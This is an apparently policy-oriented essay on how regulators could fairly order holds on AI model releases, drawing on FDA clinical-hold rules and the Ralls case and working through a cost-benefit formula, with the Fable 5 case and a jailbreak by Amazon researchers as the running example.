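Several procedural protections could limit arbitrary decisions while letting officials respond to new dangers. The simplest is to have officials talk to the developer before issuing an order. The FDA must try to resolve a problem with the sponsor before it puts a clinical trial on hold, unless patients face immediate and serious risk. In its guidance, the FDA said that discussion could resolve most potential holds, particularly those about inadequate monitoring of patients. A written record of such talks would also have helped settle whether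 Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 before the order.

Officials who had to give reasons in writing would need to identify the danger they had found, without having to list every possible danger in advance. When the FDA puts a clinical trial on hold, it gives a brief explanation at once and a full written one within 30 days, which is too slow for AI. Anthropic received its order on 12 June, so under the FDA's deadline a full explanation could have arrived as late as 12 July, 11 days after Fable 5 returned to the market. A deadline of a few days would be more useful. If officials had written that Amazon's jailbreak gave attackers help they couldn't get elsewhere, Anthropic could have answered that specific claim with its tests of other models.

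Developers may gradually learn the government's threshold from the reasons it gives for its decisions. This is probably acceptable if the test questions stay secret, because a company can't fix a problem without being told what it is.

Confidential disclosure would let officials show the developer evidence without publishing it. A foreign investment case offers a precedent. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company with Chinese owners, to sell wind farm projects near a US Navy site. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond, but did not have to reveal classified information.

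The same division would probably have worked for Fable 5. The jailbreak came from Amazon's researchers, so officials could likely have given Anthropic the technical details while withholding any intelligence about foreign attackers. This division works less well when the most important evidence is classified. A large developer may employ engineers with security clearances, but a small one may have nobody allowed to read the evidence. Confidential disclosure also does little for public trust, so the regulator would still need to publish a short summary of each decision when it was safe.

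Fast appeals are harder to design. When the FDA wrote its rules, one commenter suggested that holds on drug studies should not take effect until the sponsor had used every appeal, except where people's safety or rights were at stake. The agency answered in *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* that its reviewers had little time to decide whether a study should begin or continue. A sponsor can ask the FDA to reconsider, but the hold stays in place in the meantime. This protects participants, although the agency is reviewing its own decision.

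For AI, an order could take effect immediately and expire after 10 days unless an independent panel upheld it. The panel would need technical experts who could reproduce a jailbreak and had no ties to the developer or its competitors, and there may not be many of them. Officials would also have to prepare their case while still investigating the danger. But a decision within 10 days would come soon enough to matter commercially, unlike a court case that ended after the model was out of date.

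These protections apply only to formal orders. If officials can still make private requests backed by the threat of export controls, a company may agree before it gets reasons or a right to appeal. The law could require officials to state in writing whether a request is advisory, as the FDA's rules effectively do, and forbid them from penalising a company that refuses.

### When a hold is worth its cost

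Even with a fair procedure, officials have to decide whether a hold is worth what it costs. As a rough guide, they could impose one when

p × H × q > c × d

where p is the probability that the model is dangerous, H is the harm it would cause if it is, q is the share of that harm the hold would prevent, c is the cost of each day's delay, and d is the number of days. The cost should include what users lose as well as what the developer loses.

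Suppose, for illustration, that the possible harm is $10 billion and a hold would prevent half of it. If each day of delay costs $20 million, a 30-day hold costs $600 million. The hold breaks even when p × $10 billion × 0.5 = $600 million, where p is the probability of the harm, so p is 12%.

If officials have no test result and think 5% of models are dangerous, the hold would prevent an expected $250 million of harm, which is less than its $600 million cost. If a test flags the model and the probability that it is dangerous rises to 32%, as in the earlier example of an imperfect test, the expected benefit rises to $1.6 billion and exceeds the cost.

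The calculation also suggests how long a hold should last. At 32%, the benefit would outweigh a delay of up to 80 days, but at 5% it would outweigh only 12.5 days. These limits assume that the hold prevents half the harm however long it lasts. In practice, a hold that ends before the developer finishes a fix may prevent very little harm, and extra days after a successful retest add delay without any benefit.

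The share of harm a hold prevents also depends on whether similar models are available. If attackers could easily switch to one, the hold might prevent only 10% of the harm, and the break-even probability would rise from 12% to 60%. Anthropic made essentially this argument about Fable 5.

The estimate of harm is the weakest part of the calculation because nobody has good data on AI disasters. It is the only number that varies in the table.

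| Harm if the model is dangerous | Break-even probability | Decision at 5% | Decision at 32% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 120%, so a hold is never worth it | Release | Release |
| $3 billion | 40% | Release | Release |
| $10 billion | 12% | Release | Hold |
| $30 billion | 4% | Hold | Hold |
| $100 billion | 1.2% | Hold | Hold |

The test changes the decision only if the harm is between $3.75 billion and $24 billion. Officials should release the model even after a positive test if the harm is smaller, and hold it even without a positive test if the harm is larger.

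Averaging the estimates doesn't solve the problem. If officials think harms of $1 billion and $100 billion are equally likely, the average is $50.5 billion and the break-even probability is only 2.4%. The result depends almost entirely on the higher guess, so an official who wants to stop a model can do so by assuming a worse disaster, and a developer can argue for release by assuming a milder one. If officials had to state their harm estimate in their written reasons, the developer could at least challenge it.
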